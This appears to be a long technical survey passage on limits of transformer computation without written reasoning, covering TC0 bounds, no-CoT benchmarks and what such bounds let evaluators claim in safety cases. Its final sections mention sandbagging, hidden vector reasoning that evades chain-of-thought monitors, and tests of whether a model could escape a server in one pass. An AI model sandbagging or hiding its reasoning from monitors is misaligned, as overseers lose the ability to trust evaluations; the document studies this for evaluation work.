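The circuit family that Adleman's argument produces may not be uniform. This doesn't affect the ceiling for A5, which already assumes hardness for nonuniform circuits. But the permanent and planning have been proved hard only for uniform TC0, and Adleman's argument doesn't extend those proofs to a model that samples. An evaluator who relied on those proofs would have to test at temperature zero.

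### A fixed number of passes

He et al. prove that a system stays within constant depth if it runs a transformer a constant number of times, even when each pass reads tokens sampled from earlier passes. To prepare the input for the next pass, the circuit only copies symbols into fixed places. It then simulates the pass and samples again, so the total depth is the sum of the depths of the passes, which is still constant. The system can also run any constant-depth procedure between passes, such as sorting. The result therefore covers an answer that always takes four tokens.

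At a fixed input length, the extra passes can still help. Suppose a model can multiply 30 elements of A5 in one pass. It could write the product as a token, multiply that by the next 29 elements in the next pass, and cover 117 elements in four passes. Extra layers could help much more, because a stack of layers can combine elements in pairs and pass on whole vectors, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries only about 17 bits.

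### Retries and votes

The ceiling of 1/60 applies to a system that gives one answer per question, and does not limit success under retries. If a system guesses independently and a checker stops it at the first correct answer, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding within 60 tries. The chance rises to 1 − (59/60)¹⁰⁰, or 81 per cent, within 100 tries and to 99 per cent within 300.

The additional success comes from the checker. If a shallow circuit could check A5 products, then running 60 copies of it, one for each possible product, and keeping the accepted candidate would solve the whole problem with a shallow circuit. So the checker has to do the serial work itself or already have the answer, as a test suite or a user with an answer key might. A certificate that covers only the model does not limit what the model and such a checker can achieve together.

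This argument does not apply to tasks with too many candidate answers. A shallow circuit can check whether a proposed assignment satisfies a Boolean formula, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Retries then help only if a single try has a reasonable chance of success. If that chance is one in a thousand, 1,000 independent tries have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At temperature zero, the tries would normally all give the same answer.

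Majority voting needs no checker and stays within the TC0 bound. A circuit can run polynomially many copies of the model in parallel, count their answers with threshold gates, and output the most common one. This adds only constant depth, so the voting system is also a randomised TC0 circuit. The same holds if another model scores each answer in a single pass and picks the best one.

Voting can still raise a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer on 30 per cent of tries and each wrong answer on at most 10 per cent. With enough votes, the most common answer will almost always be correct. An evaluator therefore can't use a single-sample score as an upper limit on the accuracy of a system that votes.

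A one-pass grader can verify more if it receives the steps as well as the answer. Given a list of running products, it can check in parallel that each product follows from the previous one and the next element.

### Answers that grow with the question

A test may lead a model to write out steps without asking for reasoning. If the prompt asks for the order of five objects after every move, the answer to a 100-move question contains 100 states. The model can compute each state from the previous one, so the answer works as a chain of thought. The same can happen when a model writes a table, a commented program or a form with a field for each stage.

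For this reason, He and colleagues count the tokens of a growing answer as part of the chain. An evaluator can keep the number of passes constant by asking only for the final result, in a format whose length does not depend on the input. For A5, the prompt could assign a one-token label to each of the 60 elements.

### What a chain of thought adds at each length

A model that generates a chain of about log n tokens is still subject to the TC0 upper bound. Li and colleagues prove this with a circuit that tests every possible chain at once. For each candidate chain, the circuit already has all the tokens that each pass would read, so it can run the passes in parallel and check whether each one produces the next token in the chain. Exactly one chain passes this check, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.

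With two possible tokens and log₂ n steps, there are only n chains to try. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, ten steps on an input of length 1,024 give about 6 × 10⁵¹ chains. This number is still polynomial in n, roughly n¹⁷, but a circuit that tries every chain would be too large to build. The theorem therefore does not show that ten written tokens are useless in practice.

At log precision, the proof assumes numbers without an exponent, and *LED* (2026) keeps this condition when it restates the result. The same method works for any arithmetic that places a single pass in TC0. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) had proved the weaker upper bound L for chains of this length, and they knew of no concrete problem that such chains would help with.

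Longer chains do let a model compute more. Li and colleagues simulate a Boolean circuit using one token for each gate. The position encoding at each step specifies the type of the next gate and where its two inputs are. Attention retrieves the two values, the feed-forward network computes the result, and the model outputs it as a token. The next pass can read that value at its lowest layer, so the number of layers no longer limits the depth of the calculation.

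This method stores the circuit in the position encodings, so it needs a different model for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights for every length and simulate one step of a Turing machine with each token. Their construction requires a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation, attention that averages over ties, and positions that cannot attend to themselves.

| Tokens in the chain | Enough for | Upper limit |
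|---|---|---|
| about log n | no known gain | TC0 |
| about n | every regular language, including the A5 word problem | time about n², memory about n |
| about n² | finding a path in a directed network | time about n⁴ |
| any fixed power of n | every problem in P | P |

(The time limits ignore logarithmic factors.)

These results show what some transformer can do with a chain of a given length, but not that every model needs that many tokens.

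### How short can a chain be?

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for hard-attention models, whose heads each read only one position. If such a model solves a task with a chain that grows more slowly than the input length, then setting a small share of the input, say 1 per cent, to particular values can stop the rest from affecting the answer.

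Parity doesn't allow this, because any free bit can still change the answer, so these models need a number of steps proportional to n to compute it. The result is less obvious than it looks, because a single head can be sensitive to every bit. For example, one head can compute the AND of n bits by searching the whole input for a 0.

Amiri and colleagues also prove that multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path exists take at least linearly many steps. Every regular language needs either no chain or a linear one. The A5 word problem needs a linear chain because it includes parity as a special case, with each 1 encoded as a non-identity element that is its own inverse and each 0 as the identity. These models therefore need a long chain on A5 whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

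The proof does not cover attention that averages over positions. Models with such attention can compute parity without a chain of thought, so an evaluator can't apply the linear bound to ordinary transformers. For those, He and colleagues conjecture that solving the A5 word problem takes a chain whose length grows at least in proportion to n/log n.

This conjecture is too strong if a model's width can grow polynomially in n. A table of all products of log n elements has polynomially many entries. Two rounds of such tables multiply (log n)² elements at constant depth, so a chain of about n/(log n)² tokens is enough. The conjecture might still hold for narrower models.

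In experiments, trained models could skip few steps:

- On parity, Amiri and colleagues' models succeeded when the chain gave the running parity after roughly every third bit or more often.
- On products of 64 group elements, Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, report 100 per cent accuracy with 32 tokens but 0.8 per cent with 16.
- In He and colleagues' tests on A5, four-layer models solved the task only if they wrote every running product. Writing every second one left them at chance.

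The last result is surprising because four-layer models could track about 30 elements without a chain when they were trained with a target at every position. They had enough layers to multiply two elements per step, so training must have been the obstacle. These experiments are better evidence of how models learn to use chains than of the shortest chain that could work.

### Vectors fed back in place of tokens

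A system can also feed a model's last hidden vector back as the next input without converting it to a token, as Coconut (chain of continuous thought) does. As with loops, a constant number of such steps stays in TC0.

When the number of steps grows with n, models that feed back vectors can do more than models that feed back tokens. Xu and Sato prove that models with about (log n)ᵏ vector steps solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, if their width can grow as a power of n and each input length can have its own weights. Models with the same number of token steps stay within TCᵏ⁻¹. For k = 1, about log n vector steps are enough for the A5 word problem, while a model with about log n token steps stays within TC0. The method of trying every chain fails for vectors because a wide vector has too many possible values.

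Xu and Sato tested this with looped transformers, which they found easier to train than Coconut. On products of 64 elements, the looped model reached 100 per cent accuracy with six loops, but only 0.8 per cent with four. Combining 64 elements in pairs also takes six rounds.

Sampled tokens have an advantage on other tasks. A model can estimate how many assignments satisfy certain formulas by writing out random trials and counting the successes. Xu and Sato prove that vector steps without sampling cannot do as well on some counting problems, if randomised approximation is more powerful than deterministic approximation for those problems.

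Vector steps also raise opaque serial depth, because the steps don't have to produce readable text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, this depth grows in proportion to the number of steps. With 100 steps, the bound of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B would become about 449,000. If a system saves unreadable vectors between queries and later builds on them, the number of layers and tokens in one query no longer limits the depth.

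### Diffusion decoding

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step, using the whole row as input. Svete and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that at constant precision, a constant number of steps keeps the model in AC0. With about log n steps, it can recognise every regular language, including the A5 word problem. With (log n)ᵈ steps and polynomially many blanks, it can solve exactly the problems in ACᵈ.

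Filling many blanks at once can save steps. According to *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025), diffusion can decide whether a network is connected in about log n steps, while a model that writes one token at a time needs a linear number. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (2025) finds that diffusion with a chain of thought can use the fewest possible sequential steps.

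The order in which the model fills the blanks affects what it can compute. Svete and Sabharwal let the model choose the order and revise earlier entries. If it instead had to fill the blanks in random order and predict each one perfectly, it could not solve problems outside AC0, however many steps it took. The blank for the final answer might come first, so the model would have to solve the problem in one pass.

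A fixed limit on the number of rounds keeps a diffusion model in a shallow circuit class, but the limit may be too high to matter in a test. DiffusionGemma can use up to 48 rounds. If each round combined neighbouring elements in pairs, and the draft had room for the intermediate products, 48 rounds would be enough to combine 2⁴⁸ elements.

### How can an evaluator tell that one pass took place?

With open weights, an evaluator can run the model once and read the probability of each answer label. This avoids sampling, and if every label is a single token, the model cannot write intermediate steps before answering.

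Reasoning models normally write a chain of thought before they answer, so He and colleagues force an immediate answer. They close the model's thinking block, prevent it from opening another, and start a sentence that states the result. The model can then write up to 24 tokens on A5 and up to 64 on mathematics problems. Both limits are constants, so the asymptotic theorem applies. But the A5 lists had only 4 to 16 elements, and 24 tokens could hold a few intermediate results. An evaluator should therefore check the answers for intermediate results as well as score them, or allow only one token.

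With a closed model, an outside tester depends on indirect signs:

- A reported reasoning-token count of zero suggests that the model wrote no separate chain. It does not rule out steps in the visible answer or vectors fed back internally.
- A low output limit prevents a hidden chain only if hidden tokens count towards the limit. The tester has to find out whether they do.
- A log of tool calls can show whether the model used outside help. One call to a code interpreter could compute the whole product, so the tester should switch tools off.
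- A long delay before the first visible token can reveal a long hidden chain. At 100 tokens per second, 1,000 hidden tokens take ten seconds. But 20 tokens take only 0.2 seconds, which ordinary network delays could hide, and they are enough to write every running product of a 20-element list.

None of these signs shows whether the provider generated several answers and returned one, added text to the prompt, passed the question to another model, or ran extra loops. To rule these out, the tester needs the developer's records or direct access to the system.

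Hidden steps mainly affect how an evaluator should interpret a success. If a closed model scored far above chance (1/60) on long lists of A5 elements, an unreported chain of thought would be a more likely explanation than TC0 being equal to NC1.

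## What have tests without written reasoning found, and do they match the theory?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that models can do several dependent steps without writing anything down, and that the newest models can do many more than older ones. GPT-6 Astra follows chains of ten lookups without error, while some open models fail at four. The TC0 bound predicts neither result, because it doesn't limit what a model can compute on inputs this short.

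### Four rotations in a row

Only one of these tests used a task with a known accuracy ceiling. In that test, He and colleagues posed the A5 word problem in ordinary language to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's open-weight family. Each of 60 names stood for one orientation of an object. The prompt gave a starting orientation, a list of rotations, and a table for each rotation showing where it takes every orientation. The model had to name the final orientation. They used 200 lists at each length, from 4 to 16 rotations.

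With no chain of thought, or with filler tokens in its place, no model scored above 0.030 at any length. A score of 0.030 is 6 correct answers out of 200, and guessing gets at least 6 about one time in eight. He et al. count this as agreeing with the ceiling of 1/60.

But that ceiling applies only to long lists. At length 4 the ceiling is 100 per cent, and even He and colleagues' two-layer transformers could track twice as many elements. The Qwen3 models scored just as low on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 100 per cent at every length.

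Writing out steps helped less than the theory allows. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 on lists of four rotations and 0.29 on lists of eight. No model scored above 0.075 on longer lists. A model that wrote down the orientation after each rotation and read the tables correctly would score 1.0. The models probably had trouble with the format, which required them to find the right row in several 60-row tables.

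*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, did two and three table lookups in a row perfectly, and four in a row more than 75 per cent of the time, when the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. The tables differed from those in the earlier test, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show that a current model can chain four lookups.

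### Facts a model knows but cannot combine

Whether a model can combine two facts without written reasoning can depend on how the facts appeared in its training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing, then asked them where Russ's spouse was born. The models could answer without a chain of thought if both facts had appeared in the same training document. When the facts had appeared in separate documents, the models did no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning.

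Both cases used the same architecture, so the failure can't have come from a limit on what that architecture can compute. The paper therefore warns that artificial test conditions can produce spurious failures.

Predictions based on such failures have been unreliable. In January 2023, Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. But according to the Opus 4.5 study, recent models can do this with two or three facts that they learned in ordinary training.

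### Accuracy by number of steps

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) looked for a limit on serial computation in standard benchmarks, comparing short answers with written reasoning in Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Kurtulush estimated the number of steps in each problem by counting calculator steps in GSM8K (school maths) and equations in MATH (competition maths). The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen-2.5-32B.

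| Steps | MATH, short answer | MATH, written steps | GSM8K, short answer | GSM8K, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 88.3 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 31.0 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 21.7 | 85.1 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 15.4 | 82.7 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

(The last GSM8K row covers only 14 problems, so 7.1 per cent is a single correct answer.)

Memorised answers do not explain the pattern. When Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with different names and numbers, accuracy on short answers fell by only 4.3 percentage points on average, and written steps still had an advantage.

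The study is much weaker as evidence of an architectural limit. It labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", but GSM8K problems have only two to eight arithmetic steps. A threshold circuit can do each step at constant depth, so it can also do eight in a row at constant depth. The study also used a second language model to check what kind of computation each question requires. The second model's labels agreed poorly with the original ones, scoring 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Kurtulush's target was 0.7.

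The short answers also took more than one forward pass. The models could write up to 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH, enough for a few intermediate results. Kurtulush took the idea of a serial limit from Chen and colleagues' theorem on multi-layer decoders, and acknowledges that for these models the theorem applies only to prompts longer than 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens.

Kurtulush expected written reasoning to reduce accuracy on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice benchmarks that the study labels "TC0", but it made no difference or raised accuracy by up to 4.6 points.

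Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty with school maths. The three older models scored between 14 and 40 per cent on GSM8K with short answers. On GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the same style, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84 per cent and Astra scored 97 per cent, both without a chain of thought. The older models' low scores were therefore not caused by a limit common to all models of fixed depth.

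On harder problems, the older reasoning models still depended heavily on their chains. He et al. replaced the chains of Qwen3-32B and three smaller models with filler on MATH-500. Accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.60, to between 0.13 and 0.33, and the largest model kept the most. These results measure how much the four models relied on written steps, but not how many of the problems require them.

### Ability in human minutes

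Think Fast, a June 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, measured no-CoT ability across many benchmarks. It expresses the result as a time horizon, the estimated time a person needs for tasks at which a model succeeds half of the time. The study corrects each score for guessing, then fits an S-shaped curve relating success to the logarithm of human time.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Horizons had been doubling roughly once a year, and the study's median forecast was that they could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

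*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives September 2026 results for Astra on the same suite. The prompt instructed Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. Such checks are necessary because models sometimes reason in writing even with their thinking mode off. Opus 4.5, for example, worked on hard maths problems by writing long comments in a Python tool.

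Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to estimate its horizon reliably. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with one-token answers gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the curve is so flat that it implies success on a third of tasks that take a person 30 hours. The testers therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them.

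| Model and method | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 minutes | 50 seconds to 62 minutes |
| Astra, real benchmarks only | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the suite |
| Astra, ten hypothetical benchmarks added | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Astra, benchmarks with uniform scores removed | 9 minutes | not given |

The testers conclude that Astra's horizon lies between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from maths problems alone.

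Critics objected to the hypothetical benchmarks because nobody knows whether Astra would fail every two-hour task. One critic thought a 60 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours would be unsurprising. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and the data support only a figure above 8 minutes. The testers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it is reasonable to assume it would fail some very long tasks. They also varied the number and length of the hypothetical tasks, and the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

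The critics are right that the upper end of the range comes mostly from the assumption. The lower end is also uncertain. Among the 16 benchmarks that individually gave a usable horizon, the median was only 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure, but this median leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra did best. Depending on the method, estimates from the same data range from no improvement over GPT-5.5 to a fifty-fold one.

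A time horizon also doesn't measure serial depth. A person sorting 1,000 numbers efficiently makes nearly 9,000 comparisons, which takes about two and a half hours at one per second, but a threshold circuit can sort them in constant depth. A model might therefore reach a long horizon by doing more work in parallel, without taking more steps in sequence.

### Where Astra improved

Accuracy on individual benchmarks is easier to interpret than the horizon. The table gives results without a chain of thought, in per cent.

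| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to 10 lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract patterns) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Tower of London (planning moves) | 37 | 70 |
| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | 3 | 35 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3 | 15 |

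The testers gave Astra a new prompt and one attempt per question, while they gave GPT-5.5 an older prompt and averaged its results over eight attempts. They doubt that these differences matter much, and a change of prompt alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 55 per cent.

Ten lookups in sequence are well within the theoretical limits. A model can look up one entry with one attention layer, so a few dozen layers are more than enough. It is surprising, though, that training produced a model that does this reliably.

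Subramani tested chains of facts that the model has to recall from training. The study used 24 prompts and took 540 samples from each of two models, Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One question starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Four versions of the question identify the city more and more indirectly.

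| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| names Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| the same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| the same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The drop from 70 to 62 per cent could be chance, but the drop from 62 to 20 per cent is too large for that. The last version adds only Einstein's birthplace, which is very well known, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

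The samples repeat a small number of questions, so they show how consistently a model answers those questions but not how well it would answer others. Subramani also estimates that a person who knew the facts could take less than two minutes to answer the questions that Astra sometimes misses. So a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes does not mean that Astra can do everything a person can do in that time.

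Chains of lookups in a prompt may be easier because every layer can read the prompt, whereas facts from training are stored in the weights of particular layers. If a model identifies the river in a late layer but the fact about the river's capitals is stored in an earlier one, the model has already passed the layer it needs.

### Shortcuts through a long calculation

A model can sometimes give the right answer without working through the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because it often appears near her name in the training data, or because it is a common answer. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues exclude questions whose subject and answer may have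 appeared together in training. Subramani reduced the risk by inventing many of the questions, but accepts that Astra may have skipped some steps.

Randomly generated calculations keep models from relying on memorised answers. In one informal test, short programs updated four variables line by line with basic arithmetic, including division rounded down, and the model had to give the final value of one variable. Astra succeeded half of the time on programs about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could solve at the same rate, and about seven times as long as those GPT-4 could.

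The tester then found that Astra could predict the results of some long single-variable programs without doing every step. Integer division makes such predictions easier because it discards information. If a variable holds a number from 0 to 9 and the program divides it by 5, the result is 0 or 1 regardless of the earlier lines. A model can ignore most of the program or guess the most common outcome.

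In one of two new versions, the programs used only swaps, and in the other they used only addition, subtraction and XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. These operations don't narrow the possible results to a small range. All the models did worse on both versions, but Astra still handled programs about three times as long as the other models did.

Removing statistical shortcuts doesn't remove the shortcuts available to a threshold circuit. Suppose a program has one 8-bit variable, and each line adds, subtracts or XORs a constant:

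1. The lowest bit changes exactly when the constant is odd. A circuit can find this bit after every line by counting the odd constants so far.
2. Whether the next bit changes depends only on the operation, the constant and the lowest bit, all of which the circuit now knows. A second round of counting gives this bit after every line.
3. Eight such rounds give the whole number, however long the program is.

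With a fixed number of bits and constants in each line, this calculation is in TC0, even though it looks completely serial. The tester considered the single-variable version with these operations the best measure of serial ability. Swaps among four variables are also in TC0, because the group of rearrangements of four objects is solvable. Swaps among five or more variables are outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ. There is no evidence that Astra uses the counting method, but even perfect accuracy on arbitrarily long programs of the first two kinds would not contradict the bound.

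### The measured effect of filler tokens

The Astra testers also measured the effect of filler by appending the numbers from 1 to N to each question. Accuracy on competition maths was 77.1 per cent without filler.

| Filler counts to | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 4.5 to 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 7.5 to 11.5 |
| 500 | 12.4 | 10.0 to 14.6 |
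| 1,000 | 11.6 | 9.4 to 13.9 |

Counting to 500 eliminated more than half of Astra's errors. The gain on a set of graduate-level science questions was 3.7 points. On a benchmark of hash calculations, filler raised accuracy from 20.4 to about 24 per cent. This pattern fits the theory, in which filler adds parallel workspace but not layers. It doesn't confirm it, though, because nobody has measured how much of each benchmark a model could do in parallel.

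Earlier experiments with Opus 4.5 help to rule out a simpler explanation, that filler only leads the model to treat the question as harder or to take more care. With a count to 300 as filler, the model's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45 to 51 per cent. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well, and changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. Repeating the problem five times also raised accuracy to 51 per cent.

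The ability to use filler seems to come from training. In earlier studies, models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler unless researchers had trained them specifically to use it. In the experiments with Opus 4.5 and other models, the earliest model to benefit measurably from repeated problems was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024.

### More steps at a similar depth

OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra handled random programs about seven times as long as GPT-4 could. If both models did the same number of steps per layer, doubling the depth would only double the length of the programs a model could handle. Statistical shortcuts may explain part of the gap, since the comparison with GPT-4 comes from the version of the test that allowed them.

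Subramani suspects that Astra loops through some of its layers, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. A second pass through the same layers would give the model another chance to recall a fact that depends on a result computed too late in the first pass. Looping could help with questions that chain several facts together much more than the increase in depth suggests. Subramani offers this as a hypothesis, and no published experiment on Astra tests it.

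Better training could also produce large gains without any change in architecture. The eight-layer transformers trained by He and colleagues tracked more than three times as many elements of A5 as expected from the trend in Merrill and Sabharwal's training runs. That difference is roughly as large as Astra's lead over other models on the stricter calculation tests.

These gains are compatible with the TC0 bound, which sets no limit at any particular input length. Even a perfect score on lists of 1,000 random elements of A5 would not contradict it, since an 80-layer model with suitable weights can handle much longer lists.

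## What may an evaluator claim on the strength of the bound?

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to release. In the simplest kind, an inability argument, the developer argues that the system could not cause a particular harm even if nobody tried to prevent it. A TC0 upper bound looks like ideal evidence for this because it holds for every set of weights.

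### What an inability argument rests on

*Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard structure of an inability argument:

1. A red team, which takes the attacker's side, works out how users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm.
2. The team designs proxy tasks. A system that fails them should be unable to carry out the harmful strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them.
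4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system stays incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.
6. The red team is about as good as users and the system at finding harmful strategies.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops such an argument for cyberattacks. One of its examples is the risk that a system helps a non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The evaluator tests the system on capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking problems, and must justify using them as a stand-in for real attacks. The template also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

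That evidence usually consists of capability tests, but Goemans and colleagues also allow mathematical proofs, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that an inability argument could in theory be based on an understanding of the system. A valid certificate would help most with points 4 and 5, because no better prompt or further training could overturn it. It would also remove the problem of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

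The TC0 bound is most relevant to safety cases that rely on reading a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks for which a model needs written reasoning from tasks for which it only tends to write its reasoning down. If the most dangerous actions need written reasoning, a monitor has a chance to catch them. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, builds on this idea with a two-part argument that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought and that a monitor would detect dangerous reasoning in it.

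Schulz thinks a model probably couldn't build a bioweapon or escape from a server in a single forward pass, but proposes testing this. Such tests overstate the model's ability without a chain of thought if the model can reason in its visible answer, and understate it if the tester leaves out filler tokens or the model is sandbagging.

Inability arguments also get harder to make as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, but that later ones would argue that dangerous abilities won't cause unacceptable harm. Schulz gives two 2025 examples of this shift: Anthropic raised the safety level of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI added monitors that screen GPT-5's output for dangerous biological and chemical information. Even after a model becomes able to do something with its chain of thought, a developer may still be able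 to argue that it can't do so without one.

### A certificate for the A5 word problem

The table gives a certificate for an 80-layer transformer that must multiply a list of n elements of A5 in one pass. It uses the theorems and assumptions that He and colleagues bring together.

| Line | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | softmax attention, 80 layers, no loops or recurrent layers | disclosed by the developer, or visible in public code |
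| Precision | about log n bits per number, with each sum rounded once | an idealisation of the number formats the developer discloses |
| Number of passes | one pass, one-token answer, no tools | measured with public weights, otherwise disclosed |
| Upper bound | the pass and the sampling of the answer lie in TC0 | proved, given the lines above |
| Hardness | every TC0 circuit family fails on some A5 list at every large enough n | conjectured |
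| Input distribution | each element is uniformly random and independent | set by the evaluator |
| Accuracy | at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ, for any fixed k | proved, given the lines above, for large enough n |
| Length | n is large enough | threshold unknown |
| Success criterion | the exact product, with one attempt per list | set by the evaluator |

Every line except the one on length is proved, reasonable to assume, or something an evaluator can check. Together, those lines support the claim that, if the conjecture holds, there is some length beyond which a model of this design rarely does better than guessing. No test could refute this claim, because a model that succeeds at one length might still fail at a greater one. The threshold may also be far beyond the model's context window, so the claim guarantees nothing about any prompt the model can accept.

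To make a claim about lists of 64 elements, an evaluator has to test the model. If it gets 17 of 1,000 random lists right, as guessing would, the evaluator can report that these weights failed with the prompts used. The stronger claim that no weights could succeed would be false for a sufficiently wide 80-layer transformer, since Merrill and Sabharwal's construction handles much longer lists.

He and his colleagues sometimes leave out the condition on length. They write that on a maximally serial task, training "can never produce a model that keeps its accuracy without reasoning". Yet their eight-layer models, trained without a chain of thought, were right on 88.6 per cent of A5 lists of 64 elements. They also apply the theory to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every possible answer in one pass, and conclude that it is no better than guessing on a maximally serial task,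 however its developer trains it. This too follows only for long enough inputs.

### The same certificate for tasks that matter

Safety evaluators may ask whether a model can plan, or find a security flaw in a long program, without writing out intermediate steps. They rarely need to know whether it can multiply group elements.

A Markov decision process is a standard formal model of planning. It has a set of states, each with a set of actions. Each action earns a reward and leads to other states with known probabilities. The planner has to choose actions that maximise the expected total reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* uses the problem to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

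| Line | Planning in a Markov decision process | Finding a flaw in a long program |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, precision, passes | as for A5 | as for A5 |
| Formal task | yes, if the prompt lists every state, action and probability | only after the evaluator defines "flaw" |
| Hardness in the worst case | outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ P | depends on the definition |
| Hardness on typical inputs | no known ceiling | no known ceiling |
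| Length | no threshold | no threshold |
| Success criterion | a good plan may be enough | one flaw may be enough |

The planning certificate has a problem at its second line, because someone planning a real attack doesn't have a complete list of states and probabilities. Twenty devices that can each be on or off have over a million joint states, too many to list in a prompt. If the prompt instead describes the states through facts about each device, planning can become PSPACE-complete, and even written steps probably wouldn't be enough for the hardest cases.

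Even with a complete list, P-completeness covers only the worst case. Nobody has a ceiling like the one for A5 on the planning problems a model is likely to be given.

The success criterion matters too, because an approximately best plan can be much easier to find than an exact one. Suppose rewards are never negative and each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the previous step's. The rewards after the first 44 steps then add up to less than 1 per cent of the largest possible total, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. A circuit can plan those 44 steps backwards from the last one, at each step computing the expected value of every action in every state and keeping the best action for each state. Each step takes only products, sums and comparisons, so all 44 can be done in constant depth, however many states there are. Planning to within 1 per cent of the largest possible total is therefore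 in TC0, although finding the exact best plan is P-complete.

For flaws in programs, the certificate stops even earlier. "Flaw" has no single formal meaning, and the difficulty depends on which one the evaluator picks:

- If a flaw is any input that makes a program write outside its allotted memory, no algorithm can find all flaws in all programs.
- If the program may run only for a limited number of steps, the question is about as hard as Boolean satisfiability.
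- If a flaw is a known pattern, such as a copy command without a length check, a shallow circuit may be able to find it by comparing short stretches of code.

Real programs contain many flaws of the last kind, so worst-case hardness says little about what a model would find.

An attacker also doesn't need high accuracy. A model that finds a flaw in 1 per cent of programs would find flaws in about 100 of 10,000, and the attacker could check each candidate by running the program. Even a proven accuracy ceiling of 1 per cent might not support a claim that the model is harmless.

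### A claimed limit on reasoning depth

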